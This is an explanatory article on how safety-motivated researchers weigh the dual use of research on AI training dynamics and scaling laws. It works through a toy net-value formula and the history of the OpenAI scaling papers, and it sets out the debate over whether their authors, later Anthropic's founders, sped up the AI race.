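# How safety-motivated researchers weigh the dual use of research on AI training and scaling

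## Why the same research can serve safety and speed up AI

Research on how neural networks learn, and on how their abilities grow with size, data and computing power, has dual use because the same result can help people make AI safe and help companies build stronger AI sooner. Some researchers, organisations and funders fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control, and they face a difficult choice about whether to do, publish or fund this research. Some of them think that understanding the training process is one of the few ways to foresee the danger. Others think that this understanding mostly speeds up the development of dangerous systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

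The idea that the order of discoveries matters predates today's AI industry. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies should try to slow dangerous technologies and hasten the ones that protect against them. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later extended this from technologies to ideas. *Differential intellectual progress*, on the website Alignment Forum, repeats their definition: "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". In AI, this is usually called differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities (what an AI system can do) so that the gap between them narrows.

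### Training, loss, parameters and compute

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. At the start they are random, so the output is gibberish. Training adjusts them. The computer feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the computer compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next.

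The loss is the size of the error. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word, averaged over a lot of text. The loss on a single word is about 1.39 if the network gave the right word a probability of 25%, and about 0.69 if it gave it 50%. After each batch of text, the computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then makes all the changes together. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Using more parameters or more text takes more compute, which costs money.

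Developers don't program a network's abilities directly. They train it to reduce its loss, a measure of its prediction error. A network that gets better at predicting text about chemistry or software also becomes able, at some point, to answer chemistry questions or write programs, and its developers find out which by testing it. Two kinds of research try to connect the loss to the abilities that people care about. Researchers who study training dynamics follow one network from its first training step to its last to learn when an ability appears, whether it appears gradually or suddenly, and what changed inside the network. Some of them use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics for models whose parameters can change without changing what the model computes. Researchers who study scaling compare many networks of different sizes and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts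 the loss of a network larger than any yet built.

### Four routes from a finding to faster AI

Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that a small safety group looking for early warning of dangerous abilities finds a signal in the first tenth of a training run that predicts which abilities the finished model will have. A company could use the same signal to stop unpromising runs early and spend the computing time on better ones.

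A lab with an early signal of what a training run will produce can save money by abandoning a disappointing run after spending a tenth of its cost. The lab can also learn which research direction is more promising. If the signal is strong for one kind of data and weak for another, every competitor who reads the paper can skip the search. A board that hesitates over a huge training run may approve it once researchers can show what the run will produce. The people who built the signal also learn how to run and measure large training jobs, skills that companies hire for.

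The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) illustrates the last two routes. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the highly rated ones. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 for safety reasons, and he defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after ChatGPT's success. He said that some members of his team began applying the results to products, and that this effort grew into a separate team. One commenter guessed that ChatGPT had brought in something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and credited most of this to RLHF. Christiano disagreed on both points. He thought that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have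 noticed how good language models had become anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) introduced the term "capabilities externality" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. It means a gain in general capabilities, such as accuracy or reasoning on typical tasks, that occurs as a side effect of trying to improve something else.

### What the same findings can give to safety

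An early signal of what models will be able to do would have safety uses very similar to its commercial ones. It would help with forecasting. For example, a government that knows a year ahead that models will be able to find software vulnerabilities can get important systems patched. Such forecasts are needed because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), capabilities, deployment and revenues are all rising faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks.

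Knowing when an ability forms during training could help testers decide where to look when they evaluate what a model can do and is inclined to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the science of evaluation nascent and notes that developers and users often discover unexpected abilities only after a system is in use. The methods it recommends developing include efficient ways to infer that a model has a rare or suppressed ability that laboratory tests fail to bring out.

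Understanding how models generalise, or behave in situations unlike their training, matters because people cannot check every answer. Christiano would like to see studies of how training in areas where humans can judge the output carries over to areas where they can't. The last benefit is control over what the model learns. Hendrycks and Mazeika split "truthfulness" into accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty, and point out that raising accuracy simply makes a model more capable. A researcher who could train for honesty alone would get the safety benefit while adding much less capability.

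Capabilities research can also improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining (a first round of training on broad data), which made models both more accurate and more robust without safety researchers asking for it. They conclude that general capability has a mixed effect on safety, so you can't tell whether a project lowers risk from whether it is called "safety" or "capabilities" research.

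### Weighing a project

Some arithmetic helps here. Let *s* be the amount by which a project lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points. Let *t* be the number of months by which it brings dangerous AI forward, and *r* the increase in risk from each month lost. Then

net value = *s* − *r* × *t*

Suppose the early signal lowers the risk by 0.10 percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by two months, and each lost month adds 0.08 points of risk. The net value is 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06 points, so the group should not pursue the project.

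But this calculation compares a world with the finding to one in which nobody ever makes it. Suppose two companies are already looking for the same signal and will have it within a year. Most of the speed-up would then happen without the project, and its counterfactual effect, the part that happens only because of the project, may be just half a month. The sum becomes 0.10 − 0.04 = +0.06, so the same finding is now net positive instead of net negative.

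The result can flip again, because the same correction applies to *s*. If the companies would have published the signal, safety researchers would have had it a year later anyway, and perhaps only 0.03 of the 0.10 points is due to the group. That gives 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. If the companies would have kept it secret, *s* stays near 0.10 and the project looks good. So the argument that someone else would have found the signal is incomplete without considering what they would have done with it. The commenter on Christiano's post made a similar complaint. People who worked on RLHF had told him that the work probably wouldn't happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the defense that others would have caused the speed-up regardless.

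Christiano guessed, "wildly" in his own word, that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days, which would make *t* very small. With *r* at 0.08, three days come to less than 0.01 points. Conjecture, an AI company with safety aims, criticizes this way of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It says it is dangerous to argue that pushing capabilities matters little when others will soon do the same, and holds that the downsides are much larger than they look.

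Another reason *t* describes the situation rather than the finding is that a discovery's net harm depends on what else people have already discovered. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks others, faster when more of the prerequisites are in place. The early signal, for example, might do no harm until some companies can afford a larger run and are waiting for a reason to start one.

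### What a lost month costs

The case for a positive *r* is that safety work needs time with the systems it studies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems of any given level for safety research before stronger ones replace them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar idea, in which safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. At full speed, a company in the model spends half of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and the whole progression to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months. Going slower allows more safety knowledge to accumulate, but it also prolongs exposure to danger, because in the model each month that an AI system of a given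 capability is in use adds risk.

Few people have put a number on *r*. One commenter under *A note about differential technological development* came close, with an estimate about the time between people grasping roughly how to build human-level AI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. Each doubling of that time, the commenter guessed, could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future, though they described this as a feeling rather than a calculation. If 1% of the future's value is treated as one percentage point of risk, losing one month from a period of *T* months adds log₂(*T* / (*T* − 1)) points of risk at the top of the range. That is about 0.01 points when the period is ten years, 0.06 when it is two years and 0.08 when it is 18 months. On this view *r* isn't constant, and a month matters several times more when few are left.

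Christiano's position fits with that. He expects the great majority of useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. He also thinks that slowing progress early makes later progress faster and more abrupt, which cancels most of the time gained. He would therefore set *r* low for research done in 2018.

Speeding up AI could even be a benefit, if the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is right. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive, who will die of something if nothing changes, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In many of his models, moving quickly is best and even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting. But most disputes over dual-use research are among people who give great weight to future generations, and for them the loss in a catastrophe would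 go far beyond the lives of people now living.

### The absolute test and the ratio test

The formula is an absolute test of whether the project as a whole lowers the risk. Many researchers instead ask how much safety they get for each unit of capabilities. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends this approach as a way to avoid yes-or-no thinking. On this view, RLHF is both a safety and a capabilities technique, and the right objection to it is that it speeds up AI too much for the safety it provides. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise ask researchers to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio".

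The two tests are closer than they look. A project has positive net value exactly when *s*/*t* is greater than *r*, so the absolute test contains a ratio with a fixed pass mark. Trouble starts when people set the pass mark somewhere else, for instance at the average of the field, or when they rank projects by ratio and forget their size. Three invented projects show both problems, with months as the unit of capabilities and *r* at 0.08:

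| Project | *s* (points) | *t* (months) | *s*/*t* | Net value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, almost no side effect | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.016 |
| Large, some side effect | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| Useful, large side effect | 0.20 | 4 | 0.05 | −0.12 |

If the field gains an average of 0.02 points of safety for each month it uses up, the project in the bottom row is better than average and improves the overall balance, but it still raises the risk. The small project has twice the large project's ratio but about a twentieth of its value.

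In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares challenged researchers who say that their work advances alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) more than it advances capabilities. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working in parallel can do 900 of them quickly. The other 100 fall into four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join in, because each step depends on the one before. Suppose human-level AI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 parallel years but brings that AI two years closer. The project advances alignment far more than capabilities, but it leaves only 24 years for work that needs 25. If the longest piece took ten years instead, the same trade would be excellent. So Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about whether the scarce work is slow conceptual work or experiments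 on advanced systems.

Even research that keeps a good ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress can leave society with less time to adapt. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates two worries about using AI to speed up AI research. One is that dangerous abilities will arrive before the defences against them, which depends on the balance between safety and capabilities progress. The other is that human institutions may not speed up along with the technology. If safety and capabilities both advance twice as fast, the ratio stays the same, but a legislature has half as long to respond.

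Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to be stricter than either test requires and to aim for hardly any capabilities externality, which would rule out the large project in the table. They argue that plenty of neglected safety problems don't need such trade-offs, and that the rest of the field already advances capabilities. They also want researchers to report how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes a standard measure of capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. Their example is anomaly detection, a model's ability to notice unusual inputs. More accurate models are generally better at it, so a method that merely raises accuracy makes a model no safer than it would have become by default. But some methods improve detection while accuracy stays about the same.

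That procedure works for effects that a benchmark can measure. It doesn't give a value for *t*, because converting points of accuracy into months requires a judgement about what companies, investors and rival researchers would otherwise have done. A commenter under Soares's post warned that with so much left to judgement, a person can reach any verdict, and researchers will want to conclude that their own work does good.

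## The scaling-law papers written at OpenAI

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI measured how neural networks improve as developers spend more on training them. Dario Amodei, who led the lab's AI safety team in 2018, was an author of all the main papers. In 2021 he and several of his co-authors founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The papers let developers predict how well a larger model would do and choose how to spend a training budget, and they gave outsiders some warning of the progress ahead. People still disagree about whether the papers sped up the race to build stronger AI.

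### Counting compute and using more chips at once

In May 2018 Amodei, Danny Hernandez and four colleagues published OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an estimate of how much compute had gone into well-known AI systems since 2012. Where they knew a network's design in enough detail, they counted its additions and multiplications. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the running time and assumed that the chips worked at about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew money and researchers to neural networks, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or about 10²⁰ operations.)

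The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years, it would have grown 7-fold. Researchers who repeated the analysis with data up to 2022 found a longer doubling time of 5.7 months.

This showed developers what their rivals were spending and that spending could still rise, though it gave them no new technique. The hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, while global spending on hardware was about $1 trillion a year. Better chips explained part of the growth in compute, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

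By the time of his interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Hernandez and Tom Brown had also found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed task about 25-fold. Hernandez considered this a lower bound. Gains from better algorithms multiply with gains from using more compute, so he warned against a forecast that includes only one of them.

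Adding chips helps only up to a point, and McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where that point lies. Each training step follows the gradient, the direction of change that lowers the loss. Developers can split a batch of examples across many chips. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so adding examples makes each step more useful. Once the estimate is nearly exact, more examples add almost nothing. The authors defined a "gradient noise scale", which in its simplest form is

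*B*_noise = tr(Σ) / |*G*|²

Here *G* is the true gradient, the one that the whole dataset would give. The numerator, tr(Σ), adds up over all the parameters how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. With a batch of *B* examples, a training step makes this fraction of the best possible progress:

1 / (1 + *B*_noise / *B*)

Suppose the noise scale is 1,000 examples. A batch of 100 makes 9% of the best possible progress per step and a batch of 200 makes 17%, so doubling the chips nearly halves the training time. A batch of 10,000 makes 91% and a batch of 20,000 makes 95%, so doubling the chips at that point speeds up training by only 5%.

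McCandlish and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, from recognising images to playing the team video game Dota 2, and predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. A developer can measure the noise scale during a run with very little extra computation and use it to estimate roughly how many chips are worth using. Before that, people chose batch sizes by trial and error, and on two standard tasks they had for years used much smaller batches than they could have.

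The same three authors explained what this meant for the field in OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018). The noise scale grew tenfold or more over a training run and was larger for harder tasks. Useful batch sizes for Dota were over 10,000 times those for the simple Atari game Pong. They expected stronger models to use even more chips at once, "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems".

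### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI was already considering when to withhold research. In early 2018 it had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI, and its *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* listed possible precautions, such as assessing risks before publication and sharing some work selectively.

OpenAI tried this a year later with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 it announced the model but released only a version with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

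The delay applied to the trained model, the training code and the dataset, but the paper came out at once. The researchers described the design and compared four models of increasing size, each better than the last. They reported that even the largest could still have learned more from its training text. Any lab with enough chips could conclude that a bigger model was worth trying. The staged release was a precaution against misuse of one model, and it did little to stop the result from encouraging others to build larger ones.

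### Scaling curves before 2020

Other researchers had already shown that error falls predictably with scale. In 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each case the error fell as a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always multiplied the error by the same fraction. In 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a single formula for how error depends on both model size and data size, and used small networks to predict the error of larger ones.

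Hestness had commented on a draft of the OpenAI group's 2018 post, and in 2020 the group described his research as perhaps the closest to their own. Their main additions were compute as a third variable and a rule for dividing a budget between a bigger model and more text. They also found that data can grow more slowly than the model, whereas Hestness had found that it needs to grow faster.

### The power laws of January 2020

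In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the type of network used for GPT-2 and most later language models. They used 96 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The parameter counts leave out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, because including them blurred the trend.

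To isolate one factor, they made sure that the others weren't holding the model back:

- For model size, they trained each model on all the text until it had nearly stopped improving.
- For data, they trained one large model on smaller and smaller portions of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling.
- For compute, they counted about six operations per parameter for each token of training, and found the model with the lowest loss at each budget.

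"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) used the same batch size for most training runs, which wasted compute on some of them. It corrected for this using the theory of batch sizes from "An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" (2018).

The fitted laws, with compute (*C*) in petaflop/s-days, were:

| What limits the model | Loss | Effect of doubling it | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
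| Parameters (*N*) | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 5% lower | 16% lower |
| Tokens of text (*D*) | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute, well spent (*C*) | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 3% lower | 11% lower |

The exponents are small, so the loss falls steadily but only with large increases in resources. Halving it by increasing compute alone would take about a million times as much compute (2²⁰), if the law held that far.

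The paper removed a lot of guesswork for developers. The shape of the network had only a slight effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40, so developers didn't need to use much compute searching for the best shape. Kaplan and colleagues could also extend the early part of a training curve to predict roughly what loss a much longer run would reach. That is close to the hypothetical early signal that a company could use to abandon bad runs, although their formula predicts only the loss, not which abilities the finished model will have. They warned that a smooth fall in the loss may hide what look like sudden changes in ability.

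The most valuable advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was to train a very large model and stop early. Developers usually trained smaller models until they had almost stopped improving. The paper calculated that a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if developers stopped training it when its loss was still about 10% above the lowest it could reach. If that was right, a lab could train nearly three times as many models to the same loss with the same chips.

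### Spending ten times the compute

Kaplan and colleagues found that, to get the best result from a given amount of compute *C*, the number of parameters should grow as *C*^0.73 and the amount of text as *C*^0.27. Their fitted constants predict that one petaflop/s-day of compute, used efficiently, trains a model of about 1.3 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens to a loss of 2.66. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 (10^0.73) times larger and train on about 1.9 (10^0.27) times as much text. The predicted loss then falls by 11% to 2.37, and the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token rises from about 7.0% to 9.4%.

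In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, found a different answer in what people call the Chinchilla paper, after the model they trained. They concluded that model and data should grow equally, each roughly as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute then means about 3.2 times more of both. The table applies the two growth rates to the same starting point:

| Budget and rule | Parameters | Tokens |
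|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.3 billion | 20 billion |
| 10 times the compute, Kaplan | 7.0 billion | 37 billion |
| 10 times the compute, Chinchilla | 4.1 billion | 63 billion |
| 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan | 200 billion | 130 billion |
| 1,000 times the compute, Chinchilla | 41 billion | 630 billion |

The rules differ modestly at first, but after a thousandfold increase in compute, one recommends a model almost five times larger than the other. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about the same compute. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Epoch AI, a research group, later corrected one of the three estimates behind the Chinchilla rule.

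Hoffmann's group blamed the difference partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run. The OpenAI group had planned every run to the same length and took its results for shorter training from partway through those runs, before the rate had come down. This made shorter training look worse than it could have been. Kaplan and colleagues had cautioned that the best learning rate depends on the target loss and that they hadn't tried higher rates for runs that stopped early.

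They had also noticed that their laws contradicted each other. If the amount of training text grows only as *C*^0.27, where *C* is compute, the law for data implies that the loss falls no faster than about *C*^−0.03, but the law for compute predicts *C*^−0.05. With enough compute, the predicted loss would be lower than the law for data allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and said that the laws must break down at or before that point.

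### From text to images, and GPT-3

Kaplan's group didn't know which of their findings were particular to language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested the same type of network that October on images, video, images with captions, and mathematical problems. They found the same kind of curve with a constant added:

*L* = *L*_∞ + (*x*₀ / *x*)^α

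Here *x* is the model size or compute, and *L*_∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model, because the data is partly random. A better model can remove the rest. For 8-by-8-pixel images, the fit for model size was 3.12 + (80 / *N*)^0.24, where *N* is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the second term is about 0.02, so the loss is already very close to 3.12.

When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to name the object in a picture, larger models kept getting better even where the original loss had almost stopped falling. A flat loss curve was therefore a poor reason for a developer to give up on scale. The team also found that the best model size grew as about *C*^0.7 in every domain, so a lab moving into video could use the budget rule from text. Hoffmann later corrected almost the same exponent for language, so the agreement across domains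 was weaker evidence than it looked.

In one result, a model's score on mathematical problems harder than those in training depended almost entirely on how well it did on the training problems. Larger models did better on both, but their size gave them no advantage on the harder problems beyond what their training performance implied.

GPT-3 had come out in May 2020, between the two scaling papers. Tom Brown and colleagues trained it with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, on about 300 billion tokens. They cited the January paper as their reason for using much larger models and much less text than usual. The loss stayed close to the predicted curve as compute increased another hundredfold. Their main finding was that people could give GPT-3 a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt, without retraining it. A developer could build many products on one model,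 and OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3 while keeping its parameters private.

GPT-3 is also the clearest case of a result from this research shaping a stronger system, and it came four months after the result. Gwern Branwen, a writer who follows AI closely, recalled in *Scaling hypothesis* that researchers at first showed remarkably little interest in the GPT-3 paper and that OpenAI published no blog post about it.

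### The authors who went to Anthropic

| Work | Authors who co-founded Anthropic | Authors who joined it later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, compute estimates (2018) | Dario Amodei, Jack Clark | Danny Hernandez |
| McCandlish and colleagues (2018) | Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Amodei | none |
| GPT-2 paper (2019) | Amodei | none |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown, Amodei | Tom Henighan |
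| GPT-3 paper (2020) | Brown, Benjamin Mann, Kaplan, McCandlish, Clark, Amodei | Amanda Askell, Henighan |
| Henighan and colleagues (2020) | Kaplan, Brown, Mann, McCandlish, Amodei | Henighan, John Schulman |

Schulman joined Anthropic only in 2024 and soon left. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced Hernandez as an early researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and Anthropic's president, had also worked at OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*.

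Kaplan and McCandlish led the work on the January 2020 paper, and Amodei guided it throughout. These future Anthropic staff worked with others, including Alec Radford and Rewon Child, who helped build the software for that paper. Radford was also the lead author on GPT-2.

### The reasons they gave at the time

OpenAI researchers argued in a May 2018 post on compute that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use. They wanted people to "get out ahead of these trends rather than belatedly reacting to them". A few weeks later, in the Software Engineering Daily podcast episode *OpenAI*, Amodei discussed what the growth in compute meant for safety researchers.

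The December 2018 post on batch sizes described both sides of the dual use. The authors wrote that faster training makes more powerful models possible and speeds up research. They also said that the likely growth in compute made safety research more urgent, and that policymakers needed measures like theirs to predict what future systems would be like. They didn't ask whether removing a limit on that growth would reduce safety more than the forecasts improved it. They named a benefit that would raise *s* in the earlier formula and an effect that would raise *t*, but didn't estimate the size of either.

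By contrast, Kaplan and colleagues didn't discuss safety in their January 2020 paper. They hoped for a theory that would explain the laws, as the motion of molecules explains the behaviour of a gas. They also recommended more work on splitting large models across chips, since "big models may be more important than big data". The people they thanked for comments included Paul Christiano, who then led another of OpenAI's safety teams, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. So people who worried about AI risk had seen a draft, but the paper doesn't record what they said about publishing it.

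Hernandez gave a fuller account in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper. He worked on OpenAI's Foresight team and counted both the batch-size work and the scaling laws as its research. Koehler and colleagues introduced Foresight as one of the lab's safety teams. Hernandez said its members were mostly former physicists who wanted to understand machine learning, in a field focused mainly on record scores. He hoped their measurements would help policymakers and people deciding whether to work on AI argue from evidence. Governments might then start to track progress themselves, as Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, was urging them to do.

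Hernandez also said the work should inform people in industry. When Koehler asked how OpenAI saw the relation between safety and capabilities, he said that better prediction "both puts you into a safer space and a more capable space". This is the most direct statement of the dual use from that period, and it casts doubt on calling the gain in capabilities a "side effect". Hernandez thought that safety and capabilities were hard to separate, and that a system was more likely to be safe the more effort its builders put into safety.

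Amodei described the group's thinking again in an interview with Fortune (2023). He said that while making GPT-2 and GPT-3, some people at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving almost without end as they were given more compute. They had also come to believe that scale alone would not give models good values, so alignment or safety work was needed too. He was explaining why the group left to start Anthropic, not why it had published the scaling laws.

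## The dispute over whether the scaling papers sped up the race

Researchers who thought advanced AI could be dangerous wrote the scaling papers, which gave companies a recipe for building it. Some critics in the AI safety community therefore call Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who cared about safety but kept choosing the option that sped AI up. The founders' defenders think the speed-up was small, or that it was worth it because careful people ended up running one of the leading companies.

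### The case against the founders

Critics can make their case without accusing anyone of bad motives. In their view, a group that believes AI could cause a catastrophe, and that people need time to make it safe, should be cautious if it discovers before almost anyone else that language models keep improving as developers spend more on compute. It should say little and scale slowly. Instead, the future founders of Anthropic helped train the largest model they could on OpenAI's chips, published the formulas behind it, and left to start a company that competes with OpenAI.

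The critics also think that safety got little in return. Much of the safety work on these models went into RLHF, which made them polite and useful enough to sell. The critics say companies would have done most of that work anyway, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. On their view, *t* in the earlier formula is large and the counterfactual part of *s* is close to zero.

Much of the evidence comes from journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025). She reports that after GPT-2, Dario Amodei came to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. Larger models would also make the dangers worse. He argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and he wanted to use all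 of them for a single model. At the time, PhD students at top universities considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues doubted the plan would work, and others thought scaling more gradually would be more scientific and predictable.

Amodei wanted to hurry because a lab that is far ahead can stop and make its model safe before anyone else has one. But this works only if rivals can't catch up quickly and the lab does wait. OpenAI announced a paid service for using GPT-3 in June 2020, only a month after publishing the paper on it. According to Hao, Amodei and others felt that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had let them think they had a say in the release when he had already decided. An Anthropic employee has called Hao an unreliable source on Anthropic, although this part of her account is about OpenAI.

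### From the scaling laws to rival models

Critics argue that the scaling laws persuaded OpenAI to pay for GPT-3, that the paid GPT-3 API showed such models could make money, and that investors then arrived and rivals copied the approach. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

Tom Brown and colleagues cited the January 2020 scaling paper when they explained GPT-3's size, and Hao describes how hard Amodei pushed for the model. But Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the paper came out. Hao traces that deal partly to April 2019, when OpenAI researchers won over Bill Gates in Seattle by showing him an enlarged GPT-2. The research may well have shaped what OpenAI did with the new computer, but publishing it made no difference to the decision to train GPT-3, because OpenAI's staff already knew the results.

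Amodei also had allies outside the safety group. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to test his own hypothesis about scaling Transformers, and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible. So OpenAI would probably have trained something much larger than GPT-2 even without Anthropic's future founders, though perhaps later or on fewer chips.

The launch of the API is also documented, but it was a business decision that the scaling laws don't explain. According to Hao, Amodei's group resented the way Altman made that decision.

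The link from the API to investment is weaker. Hao reports that GPT-3 impressed researchers at other companies much more than it impressed their bosses. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to combine its compute and train one giant model, but Hao says Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them in late 2022. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers. Large Chinese companies added language model projects without dropping their existing ones. Hao concludes that no other company or investor invested in scaling without reservation until after ChatGPT.

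Executives had two and a half years to react to the scaling laws and GPT-3, and on Hao's account most didn't change course. Critics cite this to show that scaling wasn't inevitable, but it also weakens the claim that the papers started the race. The critics' best answer is that ChatGPT descended from GPT-3, so the papers contributed to the race through OpenAI's products even if few executives elsewhere acted on them. That is plausible, but it depends on a guess about what OpenAI would have built without the research.

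Rivals imitated OpenAI, but they didn't always need a paper to do it. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019, about three months before the scaling-law paper. Hao reports that he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for scaling up language models. GPT-3 later convinced DeepMind to put more resources into scaling.

The scaling laws also hurried the founding of Anthropic. One of the people who left with Amodei told Hao that the cost of training a leading model would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a competitor had to do it soon.

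### The founders' defence

Amodei's recent defence is about building frontier AI in general, not the scaling papers. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review of the essay, takes him to mean that others will go ahead regardless. Applied to 2020, that argument would imply that someone else would have found the scaling laws and trained a model like GPT-3.

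But even an inevitable development can be sped up. If a rival would have trained the same model in 2023, OpenAI brought it forward by three years. Amodei's reputation for foresight also weakens this defence. Interviewing him in 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described Amodei as "one of the very few people" who had seen scaling coming. If so few people saw it coming, the same advances might have taken longer without them.

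Amodei puts more weight on influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can lower it for the whole industry. He calls this a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and they can lose staff to a company with better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other firms nearly always take more interest in that practice.

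There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety policy influenced other companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that other companies had followed Anthropic "within a few months", apparently referring to its responsible scaling policy, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. The dates are consistent with his account. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. However, the three companies might have been responding to the same pressure from governments.

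Amodei also concedes part of the charge, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to lead a race to the top makes the others race too.

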